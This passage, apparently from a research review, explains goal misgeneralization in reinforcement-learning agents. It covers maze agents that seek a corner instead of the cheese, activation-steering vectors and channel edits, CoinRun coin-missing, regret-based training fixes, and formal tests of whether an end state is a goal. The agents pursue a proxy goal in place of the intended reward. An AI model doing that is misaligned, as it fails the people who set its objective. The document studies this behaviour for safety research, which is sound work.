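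It also doesn't measure what happens once the mouse arrives. The episode ends when the mouse reaches real cheese but continues when it reaches a target set by editing an activation, so the target is an end state only if the policy keeps the mouse there.

### Subtracting the cheese vector

The researchers edit all 32,768 activations at once by subtracting a *cheese vector* from them at every step of a run. To compute the vector, they put the mouse on its starting square, run the network with and without cheese in the maze, and subtract the activations without cheese from those with it.

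When the mouse is on the starting square, subtracting the vector exactly restores the activations of a maze without cheese. On other squares it might not, because the vector stays the same as the mouse moves.

The effect was still large. In 100 mazes, the shard theory team found that the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03. When the team added random numbers of similar size instead, the policy became partly incoherent, so the effect isn't just a result of disturbing the network.

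Adding the cheese vector, however, had almost no effect. The team had first thought that the vector might represent a general motivation to get cheese, in which case adding it should have made the mouse pursue the cheese more strongly. They then considered whether subtracting the vector hides the cheese at one location in the image from the network. If the network already detects the cheese there, strengthening that signal may not change much.

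The vector's behaviour in other mazes supports the second explanation. The vector from seed 0 also works in seed 795, where the walls are different but the cheese is in the same position, but it has no effect in seed 3. In general, a vector works in another maze only if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position. In seeds 0 and 12, subtracting the vector has the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture, but in seed 7 the effects differ.

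Turner repeated the experiment on other networks from the same set. Subtracting the vector reduced cheese-seeking in nearly all of them, although the result for the 2x2 agent was ambiguous and the fixed-corner agent had no cheese-seeking to remove. For the 6x6 agent, adding the vector increased cheese-seeking in seed 0, so the asymmetry between adding and subtracting may be partly specific to the 5x5 network.

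### Adding the top-right vector

The generator pads small mazes with walls to fill the picture, so the top-right corner of the maze often isn't at the top-right corner of the picture. Peli Grietzer, one of the researchers, noticed that the mouse was more strongly drawn to the top right when the maze's last reachable square was closer to that corner of the picture.

Turner used this to make a second vector, the *top-right vector*. He took a maze, opened a path to a higher top-right square, and ran the network on both versions with the mouse at the start. The vector is the activations for the opened maze minus those for the original. The main text of Mini and colleagues' paper reverses the subtraction, but their appendix and Turner's post both use the order given here.

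In seed 0, where the unedited mouse settles far below the top-right block, adding the vector at every step sends it to the extreme top-right corner. Adding half the vector has a minor effect, and adding 20 times the vector ruins the policy. In seed 1, a 3x3 maze, adding the vector changes nothing.

Subtracting the top-right vector doesn't make the mouse less likely to go to the corner. Turner has no explanation for this. The explanation suggested for the cheese vector doesn't obviously apply, because subtracting that vector does work.

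Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the top-right vector makes the mouse ignore the cheese and go to the corner.

Top-right vectors partly transfer between mazes. The vector from seed 0 works in seed 2, but in seed 28 it sends the mouse up and then right without quite reaching the corner. A vector from the tiny maze in seed 1 draws the mouse to the centre of the much larger maze in seed 60, possibly because the tiny maze sits in the middle of its padded picture and its top right is therefore near the picture's centre. If so, the vector represents a place in the picture at least as much as a general preference for top-right corners.

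### Moving an end state or changing a fork

A run can end somewhere new either because the end state has moved or because the mouse takes a different branch towards an existing end state. The two cases require different changes to the greedy policy.

Suppose runs enter a vertical corridor of five squares at the bottom and stay there, because the greedy action in every square above is down. For those runs to end at the top, the greedy action must change in all five squares, so that it moves the mouse up from the bottom four and keeps it in place in the top one. If the greedy action in the middle square is still down, the mouse moves back and forth between that square and the one below.

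Adding the top-right vector in seed 0 seems to make a coordinated change of this kind. In one of Turner's examples, which adds the vector at five times its original size, the edited mouse goes up the rightmost column, while the unedited mouse goes down it. If the unedited arrows point down all the way from the corner, the corner was not an end state in that maze before the edit.

Changing one arrow at a fork can move the start square into the cheese's basin if the branch it now points to already leads to the cheese, as in the ten-square example. The 40% in the resampling test counts changes to this one arrow, so it is closer to a measure of redirected runs than the averages over whole mazes are.

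Subtracting the cheese vector also changes the choice at the fork. The cheese remains an end state, but its basin can shrink. Setting an activation to +5.5 may both change the choice at forks and create a new end state at the target. Checking this would require following the edited network's arrows from every square, which the published work doesn't do.

The mouse may not stay on the corner square. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied one of Langosco and colleagues' maze networks and placed the mouse in the top-right corner with the cheese at the bottom left. The mouse had about a 51% chance of moving down and under a 10% chance of moving left, towards the cheese. If the square below was open, the mouse would probably leave the corner, so the end state could be a small group of squares around the corner. This is one decision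 in one hand-made maze, so it doesn't show how long a run would stay near the corner.

### Does channel 55 represent a belief or a motive?

The shard theory team described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese. A reader objected that it might simply encode a belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese should change the agent's picture of the world but not its goal.

One of the researchers replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" was shorthand for the part of the calculation that draws the mouse towards a place that moves with the cheese. By this definition, changing where the network registers the cheese is one way to change the motivation. Another team member added that different channels seem to trigger cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions, so each does more than encode a position.

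The reader accepted that the edits redirect behaviour but doubted that editing beliefs would give reliable control over a smarter agent with more complicated plans, and the researcher agreed.

The distinction doesn't affect predictions of where runs end, because both interpretations give the same arrows. But the evidence fits the reader's interpretation better. Editing a motive should make the mouse more or less drawn to cheese wherever the cheese is. The cheese vector works only for cheese near one position, and adding it doesn't make the 5x5 mouse more drawn to cheese.

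### Channels that push the mouse in one direction

Channel 55 tracks a position, but the network has to turn positions into moves. The 2023 student project looked for this step in the last convolutional layer. It compared two mazes that differed by one wall, so the mouse had to go up to reach the cheese in one and right in the other. Channel 121 stood out because its values added up to more than 35 when the way to the cheese was up, and to about 10 or less when it wasn't.

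The project then took 25x25 mazes with the mouse at the decision square and kept those where the channel's total was above 30. When the cheese was in the top-right 5x5 block, the way to it was almost always up, and the mouse went up. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went up in about 95% of cases, but this usually didn't lead to the cheese.

Channel 73 plays the same role for moves to the right. When its total was high and the cheese was outside the block, the mouse went right in 98% of cases. Right was the way to the cheese in 33% of them and the way to the corner in 65%.

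The project set channel 121 to zero in the 15x15 mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner, to test whether the channel causes upward moves. The edited agent found the cheese in 52% of 1,000 mazes, compared with 40% for the original. In 15.7% of mazes only the edited agent found it, and in 3.5% only the original did.

This shows that the channel pushes the mouse up. It is weaker evidence that the channel explains goal misgeneralization, because almost any edit that discouraged upward moves should help when the cheese is at the bottom. A useful check would be to zero the channel with the cheese in the top-left corner. If the mouse then missed cheese it used to find, the channel would be a general signal to go up that is sometimes wrong.

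The project's hypothesis is that many components each contribute toward a particular action and the final layers add up these contributions. If so, editing one component would change the greedy action only where the competing contributions were nearly equal, which could explain why zeroing channel 121 redirected some runs and not others. Zeroing 16 important channels at once greatly changed the policy in the maze used to identify them, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese.

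### Evidence from other networks

In *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024) trained a simplified maze network that replaces the usual nonlinear steps with multiplications, which makes its weights easier to analyse. They also trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read a network's activations, to detect cheese at one position. The probes were almost perfect even on the output of the first convolution.

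Trim and Grayston, by contrast, inspected the early layers of their network by eye and found no channel that responded to the cheese alone. This may be because the networks differ, or because information can be present without being obvious in any single channel. Even when a probe finds the information, the policy may not use it, so edits are needed to test whether it does.

Edits can also change a run without changing where it ends. When Oozeer and colleagues disabled the last convolutional layer, their agent still solved the test mazes but took more steps on average. In *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026), researchers train a gridworld agent to reach a goal that has two routes to it, then edit its activations to make it prefer one of them.

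The Heist agent in the cross-shaped maze, described earlier, is a closer comparison because the edits changed which object it went to. According to *How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?*, the same channels in the network respond to all the keys and the gem, at different strengths, and no object has its own channels.

Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made the agent take the green key first, instead of the blue key, 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 made it take the red key first 52% of the time. The agent could still navigate, so the edit mainly changed its choice at the centre of the cross. Steering methods like those of Mini and colleagues gave much less precise control over this agent.

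In another experiment, setting the activations to zero over three arms of the cross sent the agent into the fourth every time. Zero is within the normal range of these activations, but many of the study's other edits used values far outside it. An edit with extreme values can redirect an agent through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. The same concern applies to the +5.5 in channel 55, but less to the resampling test, which uses values the network produced itself.

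Not every agent can be redirected this way. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes research on an agent that plans by searching forwards and backwards at once, in an environment where changing its target isn't feasible.

For CoinRun, researchers have used small edits to blind an agent to particular objects, but nobody appears to have published an edit that makes an agent turn back from the end wall to a moved coin. Such an edit might be harder to make than in Maze, since Trinh and colleagues found little usable information about the coin in the second-to-last layer of their agent.

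## Training experiments: what makes a corner or a wall the end state

Editing a trained network can move its end states but doesn't explain how training produced them. To study that, researchers have changed the training levels and tested where the newly trained agents end up. In several of these experiments, moving the coin or cheese in a small share of those levels made agents reach it much more often.

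### Moving the coin in some training levels

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in different percentages of the training levels. Random placement in just 2% of levels, or about 2,000 levels with the default of 100,000, greatly reduced the share of test runs in which the agent missed the coin and reached the end wall. Higher percentages reduced it further. The researchers tested nothing between zero and 2%, so a smaller percentage might also be enough to greatly reduce these misses.

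These levels may have made up more than 2% of the training data, because PPO learns from steps and a run that misses the coin can stay at the wall until the limit of 1,000 steps. If a successful run takes 100 steps and the agent at first misses half of the moved coins, only 1% of all runs would fail, but they would supply about 9% of the steps.

Shah and colleagues varied how far the coin could be from the far end of the level during training. They chose its horizontal position at random, in steps of 10% of the level's length, between some starting point and the far end. Agents trained with coins in the rightmost 20% of the level also did well when the coin could be anywhere. Their training coins were at 80%, 90% or 100% of the length, so the coin was away from the end in about two thirds of the levels, but never by more than 20% of the length.

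One possible reason that moving the coin a short distance teaches an agent to collect coins in the middle of a level is that the picture shows only part of the level at a time, though neither group tested this. If the end wall is out of view, a coin at 80% of the level's length looks much like a coin at 30%, so an agent that learns to go for one should also go for the other.

The agent still started to the left of the coin in every test run, so a better score doesn't prove that the wall has stopped being an end state.

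Both fixes require levels in which the agent gets a reward for touching a moved coin. Armstrong and colleagues' method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), is meant to work without reward information from the new levels. In the example described earlier, an agent trained with ACE went back from the end wall for the coin, so the wall was no longer the end state in that level. Their company, Aligned AI, developed ACE, so the people reporting its success had a commercial interest in it. An independent test from many start positions would be more convincing.

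### Widening the region where the cheese can be

In Maze, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a top-right region and varied the region's side from 1 to 16 squares. Agents trained with larger regions did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but agents kept using location as a proxy unless the region was quite large. Langosco and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, because the corner was no longer a perfect guide to the reward.

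Mini and colleagues found that the agents with the two smallest regions never pursued cheese outside the top-right 5x5 block. The maze layout suggests why a 2x2 region made so little difference. Rooms occupy every second square, so a 2x2 block in the corner contains the corner room, at most two passages into it, and a square that is always wall. If the corner room has only one passage, a mouse heading for the corner has to walk over any cheese in that passage. If it has two, cheese in the passage the mouse didn't use is one step beyond the corner. A policy that heads for the corner and ignores the cheese therefore loses almost no reward.

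A 3x3 block contains four rooms, and the cheese can be in one that isn't on the mouse's route to the corner. This is the smallest region in which a mouse that ignored the cheese would often miss it. It is also the smallest for which Mini and colleagues ran their regressions, because these agents do pursue cheese elsewhere.

A larger region still doesn't force the agent to follow the cheese everywhere. With a 5x5 region, an agent in a large maze needs the cheese's position only near the end of its run. It therefore never has to choose between the cheese and a distant corner in large training mazes, so it can end up attracted to both.

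Small mazes provide some training for such conflicts, because the cheese can be anywhere in a maze no bigger than the region. Two of the 12 maze sizes (3x3 and 5x5) are that small for a 5x5 region, and seven are for a 15x15 region. Even so, in the regressions on 13 networks, the cheese's distance from the corner affected every network's choices, including those of the one with the 15x15 region.

### Why agents learn a place

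When the cheese is always in the corner during training, an agent gets the same reward whether it learns to go to the cheese or to the corner. Shah and colleagues point out that which of these it learns then depends on the inductive biases of the network and the training method, and on chance factors such as the network's initial weights.

A few levels that separate the two may not change this. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a simple result about such levels. Let α be the share of training levels in which pursuing the proxy can fail, and scale the returns (discounted rewards) to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that is perfect in all the other levels and earns nothing in these falls short of the best possible average by at most α. Training never finds the exact optimum, so suppose it stops somewhere within ε of the best average. If

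**α ≤ ε**

then a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere is among those it could stop at. With separating levels making up 1% of training, for example, this policy earns at least the best average minus 0.01. The theorem shows only that training can end this way, and says nothing about how likely it is.

A place may also be easier to learn than an object. Langosco and colleagues suggest that proxies in general might be easier to learn because they may depend on features that are simpler or that the network picks up more readily, and because they may provide more frequent feedback. Keys, for example, provide frequent feedback because an agent in Keys and Chests has to collect a key before it can open any chest.

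The best direct evidence that ease of learning matters comes from a game that Abdel Sadek and colleagues call Cheese on a Dish. The maze contains cheese and a dish, which share a square in nearly all training levels. The episode ends when the agent touches either one, but only the cheese gives a reward. The agent receives a stack of grids instead of a picture. One grid marks the cheese, and one or more identical grids mark the dish.

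When a single grid marked the dish, agents trained on randomly sampled levels were fairly likely to go to the cheese, even if the two objects were rarely apart in training. Adding copies of the dish's grid made agents much more likely to go to the dish, although the copies contained no new information and didn't affect the reward. They only made the dish easier for the network to detect.

Sometimes the agent's experience does contain the information it needs, but using it would hardly increase its reward. In Shah and colleagues' Monster Gridworld, an agent gains reward for collecting apples, loses reward when monsters hit it, and can pick up shields for protection. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always around, were then run in 200-step episodes, where they kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters had mostly gone. In training, they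 had often been rewarded for apples and never for shields, but a strong preference for shields had barely reduced their reward in such short episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step ones.

### Choosing training levels by regret

If separating levels are too rare to affect the average, one remedy is to train on them more often. The difficulty is finding them, because the designer may not know what proxy the agent has learned. *Regret* can help with this. An agent's regret in a level is how far it falls short of the best possible result:

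**regret = best possible average return − the agent's average return**

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this idea in Cheese in the Corner, a game based on Langosco and colleagues' maze experiment. The grid is always 13x13 and the special corner is at the top left. Each square is a wall with probability 25%, so the mazes can have loops, open areas and places the mouse can't reach. The mouse starts on a random open square. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, and the episode ends then or after 128 steps.

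With a discount factor of 0.999, the best return in a level where the cheese is *d* steps away is 0.999^(d − 1), or 0.981 when *d* is 20. The table shows the regret of a mouse that always takes the shortest route to the corner and stays there.

| Level | Best possible return | Return of the corner-seeking mouse | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner, 20 steps away | 0.981 | 0.981 | 0 |
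| Cheese 20 steps away, off the route to the corner | 0.981 | 0 | 0.981 |
| Cheese walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If levels like the one in the second row make up 1% of training and the mouse does perfectly in the rest, its average regret is about 0.01. An adversary that chooses levels to maximise regret would choose only levels like that one, and the average would rise to 0.981. The mouse could then lower it only by going to the cheese.

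This is the idea behind *minimax regret*, choosing the policy whose highest regret is as low as possible. An agent that can see the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest possible maximum regret is zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of this minimum is also within ε of the best average return for any mix of levels. With ε = 0.01, the corner-seeking mouse's highest regret is too large to meet this condition, however rare the separating levels are. The guarantee assumes that the adversary can find the worst levels and that the reward is correct in them.

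In practice, the adversary has to search. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary random sampling, known as *domain randomization*, with two search methods:

- Robust prioritized level replay keeps a store of 4,096 levels. It alternates between sampling new levels to estimate the agent's regret in them and training the agent on levels from the store. Levels with high regret stay in the store and the others drop out.
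- ACCEL does the same but also makes edited copies of the levels it has just used for training. In the main experiments, the edits could add or remove walls and move the mouse's starting square, but never moved the cheese.

Suppose only one level in 1,000 has the cheese away from the corner. About one in four batches of 256 new levels then contains such a level. With random sampling, the agent trains on that level only once, whereas a store keeps the level for as long as the agent does badly in it, so the agent trains on it repeatedly. ACCEL also generates variants of the level with different walls and starting squares.

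### Results and failures of the regret method

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of separating levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, and also trained agents with 0% and 100%. They did eight training runs per setting, each lasting 200 million steps. They then tested the agents in mazes with the cheese placed at random.

With random sampling, agents favoured the corner until about 10% of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods worked at 1%, and some worked at much lower shares. The best combination, ACCEL with exact knowledge of the best possible return, worked well at every nonzero share tested.

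Training ran 256 games in parallel for 128 steps at a time, so 200 million steps cover roughly 1.56 million levels. When 1% of levels had the cheese away from the corner, random sampling gave the agent about 15,600 of them, and it still learned to go to the corner. When the share was 0.001%, ACCEL would have sampled only about 16 such levels in the whole run. Its edits never moved the cheese, so the agent would have learned to follow the cheese after seeing it in about 16 positions besides the corner.

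So the share of training spent on separating levels matters more than the number of them. Random sampling mixed 15,600 of them with 100 times as many other levels, while ACCEL concentrated training on a few of them and their variants.

No single random-sampling threshold applies to every game. The 10% threshold is higher than Langosco and colleagues' 2% in CoinRun, but the games are very different, and failed CoinRun runs can also fill a large share of the training steps, as described above. In Cheese on a Dish, random sampling worked from about 1%.

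Longer training helped only a little. In Cheese on a Dish, when separating levels made up 0.1% of training, agents trained on randomly sampled levels gradually began to prefer the cheese after 200 million steps. When the share was lower, they still did not do as well after 1.5 billion steps as most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

The regret methods also failed in several situations. One was when no training level separated the cheese from the corner, so there were no such levels to store. A version of ACCEL whose edits could move the cheese solved this problem by creating the missing levels. The designer has to allow the right kind of edit but doesn't need to know in advance which proxy the agent will learn.

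Regret is also hard to estimate, because in most real tasks nobody knows the best possible return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tested an estimate based on the highest return the agent had ever earned in that level. If the mouse has never reached the cheese there, this estimate is zero, the same as for a level where the cheese is walled off. A strong tendency to go to the corner could therefore hide the levels that would correct it. In the mazes, the estimate was good enough to help. But in their version of Keys and Chests, where the agent rarely earns a high return in the separating levels by chance, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than random sampling.

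Training on the levels with the lowest return, which requires no estimate of the best possible return, failed badly. The mouse couldn't reach the cheese in about 80% of the mazes the adversary stored, compared with 18% of ordinary mazes with cheese in the corner. The agents learned so little that they did poorly even in ordinary mazes. Selecting levels by regret avoids this problem because regret is zero in impossible levels, as in the last row of the table.

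To check that low-scoring agents weren't simply bad at mazes, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also scored each agent on the proxy, giving 1 point the first time the mouse reached the corner. Agents that did badly at finding the cheese did well on this score and also solved ordinary levels, so they were competent and did go to the corner. The score doesn't show that they stayed there, because it counts only the first arrival.

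They also drew heat maps for one agent per training setting, using the 122 levels mentioned earlier, which differ only in the position of the cheese. Agents trained with a higher share of separating levels or a better search method reached the cheese in more of these positions. Some agents still had blind spots where they did badly despite doing well elsewhere, and an average over random mazes would hide these.

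### How earlier training affects the choice of object

In the experiments so far, each agent had one goal throughout training. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, by Jason Brown and Edward Young, studies what happens when the goal changes partway through. Brown and Young trained 12 agents to reach one object each, such as a red cross or a blue ring. They then trained copies of these agents to reach a second object, which produced 96 more agents.

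Each agent then faced all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, including some with colours or shapes it had never encountered. The mazes were 8x8 squares, and each agent played 100 episodes with each pair. In each episode, the agent reached one object, the other, or neither within 200 steps.

To see whether an agent's choices were consistent, Brown and Young gave each object an Elo score, like a chess rating. If an agent prefers crosses to rings by 3 to 1 and rings to diamonds by 3 to 1, the scores predict that it prefers crosses to diamonds by 9 to 1. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Most choices therefore fit a single ranking, although training had never required the agents to rank objects. The scores were fitted to the agents' choices, so this result doesn't show that the researchers could predict those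 choices as accurately from training alone.

They built a separate model for that purpose, in which every colour and shape has a value and an object's value is the sum of its colour and shape values. Training on an object raises its total towards a fixed target. Features that the network learns more easily get a larger share of the increase.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the target is 10, all values start at zero, and shape gets four fifths of every increase. Training on a red cross gives the cross shape a value of 8 and red a value of 2. If the second goal is a red ring, it starts at 2 because it is red and needs 8 more. The ring shape gets 6.4 of this, and red rises to 3.6. The cross shape keeps its 8, so the agent would still prefer a blue cross to a blue ring, even though its latest training was on rings.

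Brown and Young found all three effects in their trained agents. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, features that appeared in both goals became more valuable, and the familiar feature reduced what the agents learned about the new one. When two goals shared a feature, the order in which an agent trained on them could significantly change its final preferences.

Their full model also allows training on one feature to change the value of another. They fitted it to a larger set of 298 agents, some of which had trained with a distracting object in the maze. It predicted the agents' choices better than a version that used only the last training stage, and it still predicted the choices of two-stage agents when fitted only to one-stage agents. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, so order explained little of the overall variation.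 Each agent had only one training run, so the results for any particular agent are less certain than the general pattern.

Recording "neither" as an outcome is useful because a run can end without the agent reaching either object. Brown and Young treat "neither" as a competitor with a score of zero, so an object's score also reflects how readily the agent goes to it at all. But "neither" groups together mice that are stuck in a corner, moving back and forth between two squares, or still wandering.

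### Colour against shape

Brown and Young found that shape influenced the choices of most of their agents more than colour did. The cross was the most influential feature and black the least. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite with an agent trained to reach a yellow line, which chose the yellow gem over the red line 89% of the time.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents to investigate the earlier result. They noticed that the game shrinks its picture before the agent receives it, which made the line invisible about half the time but the gem only about 20% of the time. An agent might therefore go to the gem because it can't detect the line, regardless of which object it prefers. The two yellow objects were also slightly different shades.

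They removed these differences in a simplified game with small mazes and clearly visible objects, then trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed. Most still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the line was green instead, many agents preferred the line, which made it look as if they cared about shape.

The proposed explanation is that the agent receives separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow appears in both the red and green channels, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either. An agent that relies on the green channel can detect a green line but may miss a red one on a dark background, and the reverse is true for an agent that relies on the red channel. Both agents can detect the yellow gem.

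To test this more directly, they trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds. When these agents chose between a red and a green line, they split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between the lines explained 56% of the variation in how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to the red line. The random seed can therefore decide which object ends most of an agent's runs. The channels don't explain everything, though. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so shape may also have mattered for that agent.

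Accidental contact also affects these percentages. An agent heading for a yellow line touched an invisible object on the way about 20% of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore treat choosing an object in 80% of runs as a full preference for it. Langosco and colleagues' 89% isn't directly comparable, because they left out cases where the agent had to pass through the red line to reach the gem.

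Image resolution could explain part of the disagreement with Brown and Young. In Langosco and colleagues' game, the agent receives a 64-pixel-wide image of a grid 25 squares wide. That gives about 2.6 pixels per square, which is hardly enough to show a shape, while Brown and Young's agents had 16. But resolution can't be the whole explanation, because the shapes were also clear in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's simplified game.

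The two studies also differ in their colours, network designs and how they measured preferences. Brown and Young averaged over many objects with each feature, while Langosco and colleagues tested one pair. Brown and Young attribute their result to a known tendency of convolutional networks to favour shape, but Langosco and colleagues also used a convolutional network. Training the same network on the same objects at several picture sizes would show how much of the difference in results comes from what the agent can detect.

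### Outcomes without basins

All these experiments score how runs end, so they show that training can change which end state typical runs reach, but they don't map the basins in any level. In the two newer studies, unlike in the Procgen games, the agent starts each maze on a random square. But the maze usually changes when the start does, so the results don't separate the effect of the start from that of the walls.

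Abdel Sadek and colleagues' heat maps come closest to a map of basins, since the walls stay fixed. They show which cheese positions the agent can reach from one starting square, whereas a basin map would keep the cheese fixed and start the agent on every open square. If the heat map covers every open square except the start, testing all combinations of cheese and start in that maze would require about 15,000 levels.

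Such a test could reveal differences that don't show up in an average score. Suppose better training raises the share of runs that reach the cheese from 40% to 90%. The corner may no longer be an end state in most mazes, or it may still be one but have a much smaller basin. In the second case, a mouse that started next to an empty corner would still go there and stay.

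## Formal tests: whether a place the agent converges on is its goal

If a mouse walks to an empty corner from most starting points in a maze and stays there, the corner is an end state with a large basin. Calling the corner the mouse's goal is a stronger claim. Researchers have proposed several relevant definitions, which give different results for these agents.

### The mouse and the maze as an optimizing system

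Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) gives the definition closest to the language of attractors and basins. An *optimizing system* tends to move from a broad set of starting configurations to a much smaller target set, even if disturbed on the way. The definition applies to the whole system, here the mouse and its maze together, and doesn't require that system to contain an optimizer.

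A ball in a valley qualifies, because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere in the valley, even if someone pushes it on the way down. A billiard table doesn't qualify, because nudging one ball changes where the balls come to rest. A capped bottle of water doesn't qualify either, because the water starts inside and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the starting set.

Every greedy run by the mouse in a finite maze settles somewhere, so the test depends on how small the target set is. One comparison is a policy that picks a random open neighbour for each square and always moves there. In a full-size maze without cheese, every adjacent pair consists of a room and a passage, and the mouse swaps between them forever if each points to the other. The passage points to the room with probability 1/2, and a room with *d* neighbours points back with probability 1/*d*. The *d* pairs around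 each room therefore contribute *d* × 1/2 × 1/*d* = 1/2 of a swap on average. With 169 rooms, that makes an average of 84.5 swaps, which occupy 169 of the 337 squares.

Runs under this random policy settle, but their end states cover half the maze, whereas an ideal corner-seeker would end every run on the same square. Judging by the few published maps, the 5x5 agent behaves much more like the ideal corner-seeker than like the random policy.

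When the mouse samples its actions, the corner is only metastable. Flint suggests a refinement for such cases: a system qualifies if, up to some time T, it tends towards its target set. If T is the 500 steps of an episode, a corner that the mouse almost never leaves could still count as the target set.

The part of the definition about disturbances adds less than it seems to, because for a mouse without memory, being moved to a square is the same as starting there. The mouse therefore recovers exactly when the new square is in the same basin as the old one. A reader of Flint's essay raised a general version of this objection. Sampling an unlikely action also disturbs the mouse, but it often still gets where it was going.

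Changing the walls would be a harder test. Flint describes a robot that lifts a ball over a barrier, which makes the robot and ball together more robust than the ball alone. In a maze without loops, a new wall cuts off part of the maze, so an experimenter would have to open another wall at the same time and check whether the mouse takes the detour. The mouse should probably cope fairly well, because its network has no memory of the original maze and it navigates most new mazes competently.

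The evidence for CoinRun covers less of the definition. Every run starts at the left, so the tests don't show that the agent converges from a broad set of starting points within one level. The agent can handle some disturbances, such as enemies in its way, but the end state disappears if the wall is permeable. Flint allows a system to be fragile in some respects, so the agent and an ordinary level together could still meet the definition.

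Flint also asks whether a tiny change can give a system a new target while leaving it an optimizing system. Editing a robot's memory can do this, but there is generally no such change for a ball in a valley. Editing one of the maze network's 32,768 activations partly meets this criterion, since it often draws the mouse to a chosen square. To meet it fully, the new target would need a broad basin, but the published scores for such edits cover only the usual starting position.

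### Which levels count as one system

The target set depends on which levels we include. In the fixed-corner agent's training levels, the cheese is in the corner, so only levels with moved cheese can distinguish between the two possible targets.

In a maze where the 5x5 agent has two end states, we could describe one optimizing system whose target set contains both and whose basin is the whole maze, or two systems, each with a smaller basin. The definition permits both descriptions, since Flint counts a valley with several low points as one system. The combined description is true of more starting squares, but it doesn't predict which end state the mouse will reach.

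Pooling many mazes makes this worse. The target set then has to include, for example, the place far below the corner in seed 0 and the places at the top centre of other mazes. If we add every place where a run ends, every run will fit the description. *Defining optimization* discusses the extreme case, in which someone claims that a system was optimizing for exactly the outcome it reached. It also points out that most definitions count any run that starts inside an attractor's basin as optimization, even in trivially simple systems.

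Meeting the definition in full still wouldn't make the corner a goal. Flint treats goal-directed agents as a subset of optimizing systems. A tree is an optimizing system, because it grows towards its full size and recovers from losing branches, but it isn't a goal-directed agent.

### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues use a stricter test for their formal definition of goal misgeneralization. The test, from Orseau, McGill and Legg's *Agents and Devices* (2018), compares two ways of predicting a system's moves. An *agent* description consists of a goal and the assumption that most moves are the best ones for reaching it. A *device* description is a list of reactions, such as "when there is a wall in front, turn right". The approach follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that we may treat a system as having goals when doing so helps to predict it.

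A network can pass this test without planning. Orseau and colleagues mention the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo, which plays well even without searching ahead. A list of its weights would be very long, while "it wants to win at the game of go" is short and predicts a lot. So the maze network's lack of memory doesn't rule out its passing the test.

The definition averages over many possible goals and many possible devices:

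**p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)**

**p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)**

Here τ is a run, R is a reward function, d is a device, and η is the prior weight of each reward function or device. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new setting is low and p_agent is greater than p_device on average over its runs.

Orseau and colleagues tried the comparison on short runs in a grid with four coloured balloons. They report the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better fit. A run straight to one balloon scored 11.31 as an agent and 18.16 as a device. A run that followed the walls scored 45.55 as an agent and 20.09 as a device.

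Runs that change direction are a problem for the test. One run headed for one balloon, then turned back towards another. It scored 92.1 as an agent and 64.5 as a device, and lower scores are better, so the test favoured the device. Allowing the agent's goal to change during the run improved the agent score to 30.3.

Langosco and colleagues left out this allowance for changing goals. The omission wouldn't affect how the test classifies a mouse that turns off towards the cheese at the decision square, because its path up to that square is on the shortest route to both places. But the test could classify a mouse as a device if it starts down one branch, comes back and takes the other.

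### A check on scripted runs

To check the definition, Langosco and colleagues applied it to four kinds of run in a 20x20 gridworld, with every accessible square as a possible goal:

| Kind of run | Agent score | Device score | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, run goes to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, run mostly wanders | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
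| Goal moved, run goes to the new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The second row shows the case that imitates goal misgeneralization. A gap of 15.9 between the scores means the agent description makes such a run about eight million times as probable as the device description does.

A script generated all of these runs, without a trained network. For the second row, it took the shortest path from a random start to the old goal, which Langosco and colleagues designed to match what their maze agents did. The check therefore shows that the formula classifies idealised behaviour correctly, but not how it would classify the real agents, which hesitate and stop in odd places.

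The third row also supports the device description less than it appears to, because neither description did better than guessing. The script moved at random for 50 steps, unless the run crossed the usual route and followed it to the goal. Guessing among four moves 50 times gives a score of 50 × ln 4 = 69.3.

According to the paper's appendix, the script produced the runs in the first two rows in the same way, and only the location of the intended goal differs. The comparison of agents and devices can't separate these cases, so the condition about low reward has to distinguish them. The appendix doesn't explain why the scores in the two rows differ so much.

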